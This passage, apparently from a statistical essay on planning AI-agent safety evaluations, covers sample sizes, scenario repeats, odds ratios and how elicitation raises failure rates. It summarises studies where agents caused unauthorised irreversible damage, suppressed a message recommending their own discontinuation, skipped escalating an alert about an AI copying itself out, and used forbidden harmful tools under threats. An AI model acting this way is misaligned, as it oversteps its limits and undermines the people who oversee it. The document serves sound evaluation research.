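Var = {Var(pᵢ − qᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)]/k} / S

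where E stands for the average over scenarios. This is the variance in Miller's sample-size formula, with equal numbers of repeats in the two arms.

The term Var(pᵢ − qᵢ) measures how much the effect of the fix differs between scenarios, and the other term measures random variation between runs of the same scenario. Running each scenario k times averages out the second source of error but leaves the first unchanged, and only adding scenarios reduces both.

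Suppose the agent fails half the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, so its overall failure rate is 10%. The fix halves that rate by lowering the rate in the affected scenarios from 50% to 25%. The effect is 25 percentage points in a fifth of the scenarios and zero in the others, so Var(pᵢ − qᵢ) is 0.2 × 0.25² − 0.05² = 0.01. Random variation between runs of the same scenario adds 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.1875) / k = 0.0875 / k. The number of scenarios needed is the sum of these two terms, multiplied by 2.80² and divided by 0.05².

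| Repeats of each scenario, per arm | Scenarios needed | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 306 |
| 2 | 169 | 338 |
| 5 | 86 | 430 |
| 10 | 59 | 590 |
| 100 | 34 | 3,400 |

With one run per scenario, pairing lowers the requirement from 432 to 306. The saving is smaller than on the question-answering benchmarks because the agent fails only some of the time even in an affected scenario, so the correlation between paired results is just 0.31.

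Ten repeats of each scenario cut the number of scenarios needed by a factor of five but nearly double the total number of runs. They are worthwhile if scenarios take a lot of work to write and runs take little time or compute. However many repeats there are, the evaluator still needs at least about 31 scenarios to learn how the effect varies between them. Even 31 is probably too few, because the change would affect only about six of them and the normal approximation is poor with so few.

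Miller gives a similar example for two models with a wide range of scores on 198 questions. Taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. An unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6.

Lowering the temperature does not avoid this problem. Miller warns that it may turn variation between attempts into variation between questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature 0, it answers each question either always correctly or always wrongly, which triples the variance between questions. In the agent example, the agent would either always fail or never fail a scenario that previously had a 50% failure rate, so repeating it would not help.

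### How unevenly real failures fall

Khurdi's data show how concentrated an agent's failures can be. The study tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT departments. A program compared the database before and after each run and counted any irreversible change outside the task's scope as damage. In the main task, the agent had to wait for an advisory board's approval before making a change.

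Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in only one of the 20 tasks, the one with the advisory board, in five of 32 runs. Across all 224 runs it completed, that is a failure rate of 2.2%. But Khurdi ran this task more often than the others, and counting each task equally lowers the average to 0.8%. Evaluators who run the scenario that fails most often more than the others therefore need to average within each scenario before averaging across scenarios.

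No task caused damage on every run with any model, and the highest count was 12 of 16 runs. This resembles the worked example, in which most scenarios never produce the failure and a few produce it some of the time. But Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the pattern may differ in ordinary use.

The intraclass correlation measures this unevenness as the share of the variance in individual results that lies between groups rather than within them. In the worked example it is 0.44 before the fix. Khurdi estimates it at 0.21 across the 100 combinations of model and task outside the development set, and cites a figure of 0.48 from another agent benchmark, ClawsBench. These estimates are not directly comparable, because Khurdi's includes differences between models and the ClawsBench figure describes graded scores instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

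The effect of a change can vary between tasks as much as the failure rate does. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Its average success rate on the banking tasks rose from 48% to 62%. But of 104 banking tasks, the measured success rate rose in 69, fell in 28 and stayed the same in seven. Only 46 of these changes were large enough for their 95% intervals to exclude zero, so some are noise. Still, an evaluator who picked one banking task could easily have concluded that the training did nothing or did harm.

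### Counting repeats as scenarios

If each run uses a different scenario, an agent with a 10% failure rate has a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. If the evaluator instead runs three scenarios ten times each, that chance rises to about 51%, because in the worked example a scenario drawn at random has an 80% chance of being one that never produces the failure. The repeated runs therefore provide much less information about scenarios in general.

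The design effect, a standard correction, is the factor by which repeats inflate the variance compared with the same number of independent runs. It equals 1 + (k − 1) × ICC, where k is the number of runs per scenario and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With ten runs per scenario and an ICC of 0.44, the design effect is about 5, so 200 runs spread over 20 scenarios measure the control failure rate about as precisely as 40 runs of 40 different scenarios. With Khurdi's ICC estimate of 0.21, 16 runs of one task are worth about four runs of different tasks.

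Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the error by simulating 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with each task's success rate drawn at random between 0% and 100%. The overall success rate was 48%. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 attempts as independent, but 7.3 points when they treated the 20 tasks as the units. When they increased the number of attempts to 100 per task, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one still reflected a sample of only 20 tasks.

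When a fix has no effect in any scenario, each pair is equally likely to disagree in either direction, so McNemar's test remains valid for repeated runs. But when a fix helps in some scenarios and harms in others, the test can produce too many significant results even if the average effect is zero. Suppose the fix lowers the failure rate from 50% to 25% in half of the affected scenarios and raises it from 50% to 75% in the other half. An evaluator samples 30 scenarios, runs each ten times per arm and treats the 300 pairs as independent. By the normal approximation, the result will be significant in about 18% of such experiments, instead of the intended 5%. With 50 repeats, it will be significant in almost half, because extra repeats make the estimate more precise only for the 30 scenarios sampled.

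Scenarios that resemble each other cause the same problem. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks with several questions about one text, or with one question translated into several languages. These errors account for correlations within each group of related questions, so a group with identical results counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about as much information as one-ninth that number of independent questions.

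Small correlations can matter when groups are large. Kotawala compared the models ranked fourth and fifth on a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The intraclass correlation of their differences was only 0.036, but subjects averaged about 859 questions each. Allowing for the correlation multiplied the number of questions needed by about 31, from a few hundred to 13,621, which is more than the benchmark contains. These estimates rest on only 14 groups and depend on how the analyst defines the groups.

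Agent scenarios built from one template are like questions about a shared text. Ten scenarios that differ only in the name of the company or the file are closer to ten repeats of one scenario than to ten separate scenarios. *Consistency Is Not Correction* found repeated tasks in its own test set, a text-based game in which a model carries out household tasks. Only 26 of the 30 numbered tasks were distinct. The study ran each numbered task three times under two methods, and all 90 pairs of results agreed. If the pairs were independent, the true share of discordant pairs would be below 3.3%, at 95% confidence. Counting only the 26 distinct tasks raises that upper limit to 10.9%.

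To account for both sources of noise, the evaluator can compute the difference between the arms in each scenario (or family of related scenarios) and calculate the standard error from how much these differences vary. This works poorly with only a handful of scenarios, because so few differences give an unreliable estimate of the variation between scenarios.

### What a study of one scenario can claim

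A study with 432 runs per arm of a single scenario can show that a fix halved the failure rate in that scenario, but not how the fix performs in others. S is 1 in the variance formula, so more repeats don't reduce the term for differences between scenarios. The evaluator can't estimate that term either, because that takes at least two scenarios.

In the worked example, four out of five scenarios never produce the failure. If an evaluator picks one of these, the fix will appear to do nothing, however many runs the evaluator does. If the evaluator picks a scenario because the agent fails in it, the fix will appear to lower the failure rate by 25 points, five times its average effect.

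*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study that ran coding agents repeatedly on one task, estimates that detecting the effect of one particular model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling the agents apart takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. It notes that studies with many tasks and few attempts at each instead measure how an agent does across a range of tasks. The ranking of the agents also reversed between models, so even on this one task, an agent's result with one model did not carry over to another.

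Sometimes an evaluator cares only about a single scenario or a fixed list of them. A developer whose agent once deleted a customer's records may want to know whether it would still do so in the same situation. For a claim about a fixed list, the variation between scenarios drops out of the formula. In the worked example, with exactly a fifth of the listed scenarios affected, 275 runs per arm are enough to detect the fall, however many scenarios the developer divides them among. Milletarì and Kundu likewise note that more attempts can measure the average on a fixed benchmark as precisely as one likes, but can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

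One scenario is also enough to show that a behaviour is possible, but measuring how often it occurs there takes many runs. Opus 4.6 did damage in five of 32 runs, which gives an exact 95% interval of 5% to 33%. *evalpower*, Khurdi's software for calculating such intervals, gives an upper limit of 20.6% for a scenario with no failures in 16 runs. Each interval describes the failure rate only for the scenario tested.

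### Borrowing information between scenarios

When an evaluator has many scenarios and only a few runs of each, separate estimates of the scenarios' failure rates are very noisy, since one failure in five runs could come from almost any failure rate. A single pooled rate hides the differences between scenarios. Hierarchical models compromise between the two through partial pooling. They assume that the scenarios' failure rates come from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from all the data, and pull each scenario's estimate towards the average. The pull is stronger for scenarios with fewer runs.

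*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a beta-binomial model of this kind for accuracy scores. The beta distribution describes how success rates vary between tasks, and the binomial describes the random variation in results within each task. The paper recommends this approach particularly when some tasks have far fewer items than others.

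Suppose the scenarios have an average failure rate of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.2. The estimated failure rate for a scenario with three failures in five runs is then 38% instead of 60%, and for one with no failures in five runs it is 4% instead of zero. With 30 failures in 50 runs, the estimate is 56%, close to the measured 60%, because the scenario's own data outweigh the data from the others.

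*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical models to decide when to stop testing. It nests repeated answers within items, and items within combinations of model and task. An evaluator can then stop repeating an item once the estimate of its rate is precise enough, and stop testing a combination once the estimate of its overall rate is precise enough.

Partial pooling makes better use of the runs, but it can't replace missing scenarios. Three or four scenarios provide little information about the common distribution, so the results depend heavily on what the evaluator assumed about it. The beta distribution may also fit badly if most scenarios never produce the failure and a few produce it half the time. Pulling every estimate towards the average could then make a dangerous scenario look safer than it is.

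## When does a higher base rate reduce the number of runs needed?

A higher failure rate reduces the number of runs needed only if the fix keeps enough of its effect under the conditions that raised the rate. Detecting a fix that cuts the agent's failure rate from 10% to 5% takes 432 runs per arm. If elicitation raises the rate without the fix to 40% and the fix still halves it, to 20%, then 79 runs per arm are enough. If the fix still removes only five percentage points, leaving 35%, the evaluator needs 1,468 runs per arm, more than three times as many as without elicitation.

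The fix could also have an effect between these two, multiplying the odds of failure by the same factor at either base rate. The odds are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing, so they are 1 to 9 at a rate of 10% and 1 to 19 at 5%. Lowering the rate from 10% to 5% therefore multiplies the odds by 9/19, or 0.474 (the odds ratio). At a rate of 40% the odds are 2 to 3. Multiplying them by 0.474 gives 6 to 19, a failure rate of 24%, and telling 40% from 24% takes 130 runs per arm.

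The next table shows the results of the two-arm formula under each assumption. The percentages in brackets are the failure rates with the fix if the odds ratio stays at 0.474.

| Failure rate without the fix | Runs per arm if the fix halves the rate | Runs per arm if the odds ratio stays the same | Runs per arm if the fix removes five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,671 | 4,188 (0.5%) | impossible |
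| 10% | 432 | 432 (5%) | 432 |
| 20% | 197 | 226 (10.6%) | 903 |
| 40% | 79 | 130 (24%) | 1,468 |
| 50% | 55 | 116 (32.1%) | 1,562 |
| 70% | 29 | 118 (52.5%) | 1,374 |
| 90% | 14 | 237 (81%) | 683 |

All three assumptions describe the same fix at 10%, so no amount of data collected at 10% can show which one is right.

### What clinical trials assume

Medical researchers have long made trials smaller by enrolling people who are likely to have the event that a drug should prevent, a method known as prognostic enrichment. The FDA guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2019) compares a fall in mortality from 10% to 5% with one from 1% to 0.5%. The relative effect is the same, but by the formula, the trial in high-risk patients needs 432 patients per arm instead of 4,671.

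The reason is that power depends on observing events, as *BioPETsurv*, a paper on software for planning such trials, explains. When a treatment halves the failure rate, the formula simplifies to n = 2.80² × (6/p − 5), where p is the rate without the treatment. The expected number of control failures, n × p, is then between 31 and 47 for every p up to 40%. The evaluator therefore needs a few dozen control failures at any of these rates, and a higher rate produces them in fewer runs.

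The FDA's main example is a trial of the heart-failure drug enalapril in very ill patients, 44% of whom died within six months without the drug. Enalapril cut mortality by 40%, and 253 patients were enough to show it. Later trials in less ill patients enrolled 2,000 to 4,000 and had to count other bad outcomes besides death, because too few patients died early on. But the relative effect was also greater in the sicker patients, so their higher death rate only partly explains why the first trial needed fewer patients. The FDA warns that high-risk patients can also respond less to treatment.

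Planners often assume that the effect stays the same when the base rate is higher. For a hypothetical drug that slows progression by 20% in every subtype, *Comparative analysis of progression milestones across Parkinson's disease* estimates that a three-year trial would need 1,396 patients per arm if it enrolled all subtypes, 715 if it enrolled only a rapidly progressing one, and 2,376 if it enrolled only a slowly progressing one.

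The assumption is harder to defend for agents. A trial selects patients who were already at high risk, but an evaluator who adds pressure to a prompt changes the agent's situation, and the fix may not work the same way there.

### Why most of the saving comes before 40%

If the odds ratio stays the same as the base rate rises, the number of runs needed falls quickly at first, levels off, and then rises again. A fix with a constant odds ratio shifts the logarithm of the odds by a constant amount, δ. When δ is small, this shift changes a failure rate p by about δ × p(1 − p), so the difference the evaluator is looking for is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). The noise term in the two-arm formula is also roughly proportional to p(1 − p), and the formula divides it by the square of the difference. The number of runs is therefore roughly proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)].

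At a failure rate of p, one run provides p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the log-odds of failure. This is 0.09 at a failure rate of 10%, 0.16 at 20%, 0.24 at 40% and 0.25 at 50%. Raising the rate from 10% to 40% multiplies the information in a control run by 2.7, and raising it further to 50% adds only 4%. The table shows a larger saving in runs, a factor of 3.3, because elicitation also raises the treatment arm's failure rate from 5%, where a run provides very little information, to 24%.

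The test needs the fewest runs, 112 per arm, when the failure rate is 59% without the fix and 41% with it. At higher rates, a ceiling effect raises the number again, because successes become rare and are as hard to count as failures are at a low rate. At 90% the test takes 237 runs per arm, about as many as at 20%.

An increase in the odds of failure takes more runs to detect when the failure rate is near 0% or 100%. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) treats the following four changes as roughly equal, and each approximately doubles the odds. A rise from 1% to 2% takes 2,316 runs per arm to detect, from 5% to 10% takes 432, from 33% to 50% takes 128, and from 96% to 98% takes 1,139.

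Neither of the other assumptions produces this shape. If the fix halves the rate, there is no ceiling, because the difference keeps growing with the rate. If the fix removes five percentage points, the difference stays constant while the noise grows as the rate approaches 50%, so moderate elicitation increases the number of runs needed.

### How much of its effect the fix can lose

An evaluator who suspects that the fix will work less well under elicitation can calculate how much worse it may work before elicitation stops saving runs. Elicitation breaks even when the noise term divided by the squared difference is 55, the same as for a fall from 10% to 5%. With a control rate of 40%, that means

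[0.24 + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (0.4 − p₂)² = 55

and the solution is p₂ = 30.9%. The odds ratio between 40% and 30.9% is 0.67. If the odds ratio under elicitation is below 0.67, the elicited test needs fewer than 432 runs per arm, and if it is above 0.67, the test needs more.

The natural logarithm of 0.67 is about −0.40, compared with −0.75 for the original odds ratio of 0.474. The fix can therefore lose 47% of its effect in log-odds before the advantage disappears. A fix that prevents half of all failures in the ordinary condition would still break even if it prevented 23% of failures under elicitation, but it would have to lower the failure rate by 9.1 percentage points instead of five.

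The share of its effect that the fix can lose before elicitation stops saving runs depends on how far elicitation raises the rate. This margin is 31% at a control rate of 20%, peaks at about 49% between 50% and 60%, and drops to 24% at 90%. Breaking even is a low standard, since elicitation takes work and makes the result harder to interpret. To halve the number of runs at a control rate of 40%, the fix can lose no more than 24% of its effect, and a fix that still removes only five points has lost 71%.

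These figures are based on a true elicited rate of 40%. An evaluator who picked the condition because its measured rate was high may have overestimated the true rate.

### Matching the assumption to the fix

Each column of the table corresponds to a different account of how the fix works.

Retraining might weaken an agent's general tendency to take forbidden shortcuts. If pressure raises the log-odds of taking a shortcut and retraining lowers them by a fixed amount, the odds ratio between the retrained and original agents is the same at every level of pressure.

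Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this kind of addition in small language models. They showed a model up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopath, then asked whether it would say various statements. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona by adding a vector to its internal activations. In their theory, the model's log-odds of adopting the persona are the sum of a starting value, which steering changes, and the evidence from the examples. The probability of a persona-like answer should then follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and steering should shift the curve sideways. The theory's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

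If we treat the examples as the elicitation and steering as the fix, this supports a constant odds ratio. But the evidence is limited, because the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, most of the tasks required only a single yes-or-no answer, and a high correlation across a whole curve doesn't prove that the odds ratio is constant along it.

An agent also makes many decisions in a run. Suppose these give it many independent chances to fail, each with a small probability, and the fix reduces all of those probabilities by the same proportion. A fix that would lower the failure rate per run from 10% to 5% would then lower a 40% rate to 22%, a change that takes 100 runs per arm to detect. That is between the results for halving the rate and for a constant odds ratio.

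Other fixes block a particular route to failure. For example, a check that intercepts deletions made through one tool might prevent failure in half of the runs that would otherwise fail. If elicitation increases failures through every route in the same proportion, the check still prevents half of them.

This reasoning goes back to Mindel Sheps, who argued in 1958 that researchers should measure a beneficial treatment by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, explain when that share is stable, using the example of penicillin, which prevents rheumatic fever in some patients with a throat infection. Suppose that the drug never causes the fever, and that the patients it protects are equally common in two groups and no more or less likely than others to be at high risk. The drug then prevents the same share of cases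 in both groups, however much their untreated risks differ. Huitfeldt and colleagues call these strong assumptions.

For example, *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) cites data showing that blood pressure drugs cut the risk of stroke by 40% both in patients with a five-year risk of 1.5% and in patients with a five-year risk of 20%. Detecting that effect would take about 5,200 patients per arm in the first group and 326 in the second.

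A fix to an agent can violate both conditions. An agent that finds one tool blocked may turn to another, especially under pressure, so the check may cause failures by a route the agent wouldn't otherwise have used. Pressure may also increase failures by some routes more than others. Suppose that half of the original failures, 5% of runs, go through the tool with the check. If elicitation adds 30 points of failures that all go through other tools, the check lowers the rate only from 40% to 35%, and the test takes 1,468 runs per arm. If the added failures all go through the checked tool, the rate falls from 40% to 5%, and 19 runs per arm are enough, but this 35-point fall is weak evidence of what the check does in ordinary use.

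Strong pressure can also stop a fix from working. A sentence in the prompt telling the agent not to delete files may work when the agent has no particular reason to delete them, but fail when it sees no other way to complete its task. The odds ratio then moves towards 1 as the pressure grows. In a ceiling effect, by contrast, the fix still shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but the shift is hard to detect because nearly every run fails.

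The number of runs needed can be higher than the five-point column suggests. Colnet and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which the treatment is a game of Russian roulette. It adds a one-in-six chance of death, but it can kill only people who would otherwise have survived, so its absolute effect shrinks as other causes of death become more common. Pressure can shrink the effect of a fix in the same way. Suppose the pressure gives every run an extra one-in-three chance of failing that the fix can't change. The control rate rises from 10% to 40%, but a third of the runs that the fix would have saved now fail anyway. The treated rate is 36.7%, and detecting the difference takes 3,336 runs per arm.

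Evaluators will usually have to choose among these accounts from their knowledge of the fix, because testing them takes too many runs. At a control rate of 40%, a constant odds ratio predicts a treated rate of 24%, and a constant relative reduction predicts 20%. Distinguishing the two would take more than 800 runs of the treatment arm, even if the evaluator knew all the other rates exactly. Detecting that pressure has overwhelmed the fix would take far fewer, because the treated rate would then be 35% or higher.

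### A ceiling that the average hides

Elicitation can hit the ceiling even when the average failure rate is well below 50%. Suppose again that the agent fails half the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, and that the fix lowers the rate in the affected scenarios to 25%. The odds ratio within those scenarios is one-third.

Now suppose that elicitation raises the failure rate in the affected scenarios from 50% to 80%, leaves the others at zero, and doesn't change the fix's odds ratio within scenarios. The fix then lowers the rate in the affected scenarios from 80% to 57%. Across all scenarios, the average rate falls from 16% to 11.4%, a smaller drop than the original drop from 10% to 5%. With independent arms and a different scenario for every run, the test needs 885 runs per arm instead of 432. It needs more runs because all the failures come from scenarios where the rate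 is already close to the ceiling, even though the average is only 16%.

If elicitation instead makes the agent fail half the time in four-fifths of the scenarios, and the fix works as before in each of them, the average falls from 40% to 20%, and 79 runs per arm are enough. Eliciting failures in more scenarios therefore saves more runs than raising the failure rate in scenarios where the agent already fails. Evaluators can check the failure rate in each scenario before using stronger elicitation.

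This example also shows that the odds ratio is non-collapsible, which means that the odds ratio for an average can differ from the one within every group. In the ordinary condition the odds ratio is 0.33 in every affected scenario but 0.47 for the average failure rate. Under the stronger elicitation the odds ratio for the average rises to 0.68, although it is still 0.33 within those scenarios. Colnet and colleagues give a medical example in which the odds ratio is 0.17 among both women and men but 0.26 for everyone together. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examines how this property biases results when researchers combine clinical trials. An evaluator who assumes a constant odds ratio has to decide whether it is constant within scenarios or for the average, because it generally can't be both.

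### Odds ratios, relative rates and absolute differences

Järviniemi and colleagues argue for measuring effects on the log-odds scale. They measured how 12 features of a scenario, such as a threat to replace the agent, affected how often 23 models did things that people would disapprove of. Their regression gives each combination of model and scenario its own starting log-odds and lets each feature add a fixed amount. They object to absolute differences because a change from 1% to 5% and one from 50% to 54% are both four points, although the first is a much larger relative change. This is a good reason to report odds ratios, but it doesn't show that a fix will have the same odds ratio under pressure. The regression doesn't show this either, because it assumes that effects add on the log-odds scale.

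The odds ratio also has a mathematical advantage, because any odds ratio is possible from any starting rate (*On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference*, 2015). By contrast, a rate that starts at 50% can't more than double or change by more than 50 points, as *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) notes. So a pressure that triples a failure rate of 10% can't also triple one of 50%. This argument matters little for fixes, because a fix can halve any failure rate.

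Another weakness of relative rates is that the conclusion can depend on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) shows this with the risks of men and women, and it also happens in the agent example. With a constant odds ratio, the fix reduces failures by 50% in the ordinary condition and by 40% under elicitation, so it seems to work less well under elicitation. But it raises the share of clean runs by 6% in the ordinary condition (from 90% to 95%) and by 27% under elicitation (from 60% to 76%), so it seems to work better under elicitation. The odds ratio is 0.474 in both conditions, and counting successes only replaces it with its reciprocal. One reply to this objection is Sheps's argument that failures are the right thing to count if the fix only ever prevents failures.

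Medical statisticians still disagree about which effect measure carries over best between groups with different risks. *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* recommends that clinical researchers replace the relative risk with the odds ratio. *Hidden in Plain Sight* accepts only that a common odds ratio is possible across groups with very different risks. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) notes that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep the risk ratio, the risk difference or the odds ratio constant. There is no general mechanism for agents either, so the choice of measure has to depend on the particular fix.

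The main objection to both ratios is that harm in use depends on absolute rates. *What's the Risk* illustrates this with two comparisons that have the same relative risk, 0.1% against 0.2% and 45% against 90%. The extra risk is 0.1 percentage points in the first and 45 points in the second. *Causal inference methods for small non-randomized studies* (2020) reports a common view that clinical decision-makers care more about the absolute difference than about relative measures such as the odds ratio. The absolute difference is also easy to average across scenarios, because the overall difference is the mean of the individual differences.

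This is a strong objection to using an odds ratio to decide whether to adopt a fix, but not to using one to plan a test. With an odds ratio of 0.474, a fix prevents 160 failures per 1,000 runs if the agent would otherwise fail in 40% of runs, 50 if it would fail in 10%, and about 0.5 if it would fail in 0.1%. A developer weighing the fix against its drawbacks, such as a slower agent or more refusals of harmless requests, therefore needs to know the failure rate in ordinary use.

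## How far does elicitation raise failure rates in practice?

The published effects of elicitation range from none to an increase in the failure rate from about 4% to 78%, and the same method can work strongly on one model and hardly at all on another. Raising a failure rate from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds of failure by six. Some methods have a larger effect than that, but the largest effects often occur in studies that define failure loosely or give the model extra chances to fail.

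Evaluators have six main methods of eliciting failures. They can give the agent a goal that conflicts with what people want, threaten it or set a deadline, tell it to act independently, give it more opportunities to fail within one run, have a second model try to make it fail, or test a more failure-prone model.

### Goals, threats and permission to act

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured the effects of goals, threats and permission in a single experiment. They built 11 environments, each giving the agent an opportunity to fail in a particular way. In one, an assistant that picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, an agent acting as a security analyst can fail to escalate an alert about an AI copying itself out of the company's systems.

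They then varied 12 factors randomly and independently. Six affect whether misbehaviour would serve the agent's goals, such as a goal in its instructions, a conflict between that goal and the company's plans, a threat to replace the agent, and the chance that someone will review its actions. The other six include instructions about independence, the amount of irrelevant material and the calendar date. Runs with a threat therefore have the same mix of goals, instructions and dates, on average, as runs without one, so a difference in their failure rates is evidence about the threat's effect.

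The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and, using GPT-5 as the judge, classified 21% as failures. This is not an ordinary failure rate, because the first versions of the environments typically produced no failures and the researchers changed them until failures appeared. That carries a risk of circular analysis. They also favoured conditions they expected to cause failures. About 75% of runs had a goal conflict, half had a threat of replacement, and 70% had instructions encouraging independence.

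To separate the factors' effects, they fitted the regression described earlier, in which each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of failure. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from an assumption about the likely size of each effect and updates it with the data. They initially assumed that each effect would most likely multiply or divide the odds of failure by no more than seven. That range is wide enough for hundreds of thousands of runs to outweigh the assumption.

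The largest effects came from goals in the instructions, goal conflicts, instructions to act independently or to consult people, and explicit bans on actions people would disapprove of. So an evaluator can also raise the failure rate by leaving out such a ban. When a goal or goal conflict clearly affected a model in a given environment, it raised the failure rate 92% of the time. Overall, the six factors that affect what the agent stands to gain explained about as much of the behaviour as the other six.

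Threats had less consistent effects than goals. The prospect of human review had a weaker effect still, as did whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. These comparisons depend on how strongly the researchers applied each factor. They often described goal conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, but only hinted that an action would be ineffective. For example, if the agent could fail by not sending an email, the user's calendar might show a meeting with the recipient later that day, so the information would get through anyway. A weak effect may therefore mean only that the agent didn't notice the hint.

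### From an odds ratio to a failure rate

Järviniemi and colleagues report each effect as an odds ratio and use a ratio of 2 as their reference value. A factor that doubles the odds raises a failure rate of 10% to 18%. If effects add on the log-odds scale, two such factors would raise it to 31% and three to 47%. Going from 10% to 40% therefore takes between two and three doublings of the odds, so an evaluator will usually have to combine several methods unless one is very strong.

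It is uncertain whether the effects add. The researchers checked a few combinations, such as whether an action's effectiveness matters more when the agent has a stated goal, and found no significant interactions. They did little further testing, partly because interactions are hard to estimate. They also repeated a selection of configurations 30 times each to see how much of the variation was predictable. An expanded regression that included environment-specific features accounted for about half of it on average. The regression is therefore only a rough guide to the failure rate under any one combination of pressures.

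### What the strongest effect consists of

Goal conflict had its largest effects on the Claude 4.5 models, mainly in one environment. In it, a user asks an assistant to email a colleague and oppose an imminent purchase of computer chips, and the judge counts a failure if the assistant doesn't send the email. Without a goal conflict, these models almost never failed. Across all conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 59% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 53% and Opus 4.5 in 14%. If nearly all of these failures occurred in the 75% of runs with a goal conflict, the failure rates in those runs were about 79%, 71% and 19%.

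This greatly raises the measured failure rate. But when Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the models often asked the user to confirm the request before sending the email. The judge counted this as a failure because the decision was urgent and the user was busy, though a careful human assistant might have done the same. A fix that lowered this failure rate might only make the agent less willing to ask questions.

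A repeat analysis excluded four environments in which the "failure" might be well-intentioned or a misunderstanding. Most effects hardly changed, but the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. So the method's apparent strength depends heavily on which behaviour the evaluator counts as a failure.

### Twelve messages of rising pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested a much heavier form of pressure. It has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI's attempts to copy itself or gain resources). In each one, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful tool for its task. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can finish the task only by breaking the rule. The agent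 also learns that the error is not its own fault.

The agent first gets the task without pressure, then up to 12 messages of increasing urgency from increasingly senior people. There are six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses, threats to the agent and offers of more power. A deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The agent has up to 12 turns at each stage and remembers all earlier stages. The run ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or the messages run out.

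The average score across 12 models rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with all the messages. The table below shows the eight models that scored below 20% without pressure. Its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | No pressure | Maximum pressure | Odds multiplied by | Expected from 13 independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 5.2 | 25% |
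| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 91 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 17 | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 5.8 | 48% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 2.2 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 9.2 | 81% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 2.7 | 89% |

Across all 12 models, the median odds ratio is about 4.5, which would raise a failure rate of 10% to 33%. But the effect on one model is a poor predictor of the effect on another. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same score without pressure, but under pressure one scored 12% and the other 78%.

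Even the scores without pressure come from unusual conditions, because the safe tool never works. They are a baseline for measuring the effect of the messages, but they are weak evidence of how often these models would choose a harmful tool when a safe one works.

### More chances to fail

Sehwag and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent calls the harmful tool at any stage, so an agent under maximum pressure has 13 opportunities to fail, while an agent without pressure has one. More opportunities raise the failure rate even if nothing else changes. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of failing at each of six independent opportunities has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of failing at least once, which is about the same increase as doubling the odds of failure three times.

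The last column of the table shows the expected benchmark score if the messages had no effect and the agent had an independent chance of failing at each of the 13 stages, equal to its score without pressure. GPT-4o's score of 46.1% almost exactly matches its expected score. Its failures occurred at stage 5.8 on average, counting the stage without pressure as zero, compared with 5.3 if the chance of failing were constant. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeded its expected score. To reach the score it got, its chance of failing would have to average about 11% per stage, three times its score without pressure.

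The pressure may still have affected the other models, because the stages are not independent. An agent that refuses the harmful tool once in a scenario will often refuse it again, and it can see its earlier refusals, so repeated chances add less than they would if the stages were independent. Suppose, as in the worked example, that an agent fails half the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. Six chances then raise its average failure rate from 10% to only about 20%, because it still never fails in the other four-fifths. For most of the models in the table, the real effect of 13 chances could be anywhere between zero and the figure in the last column.

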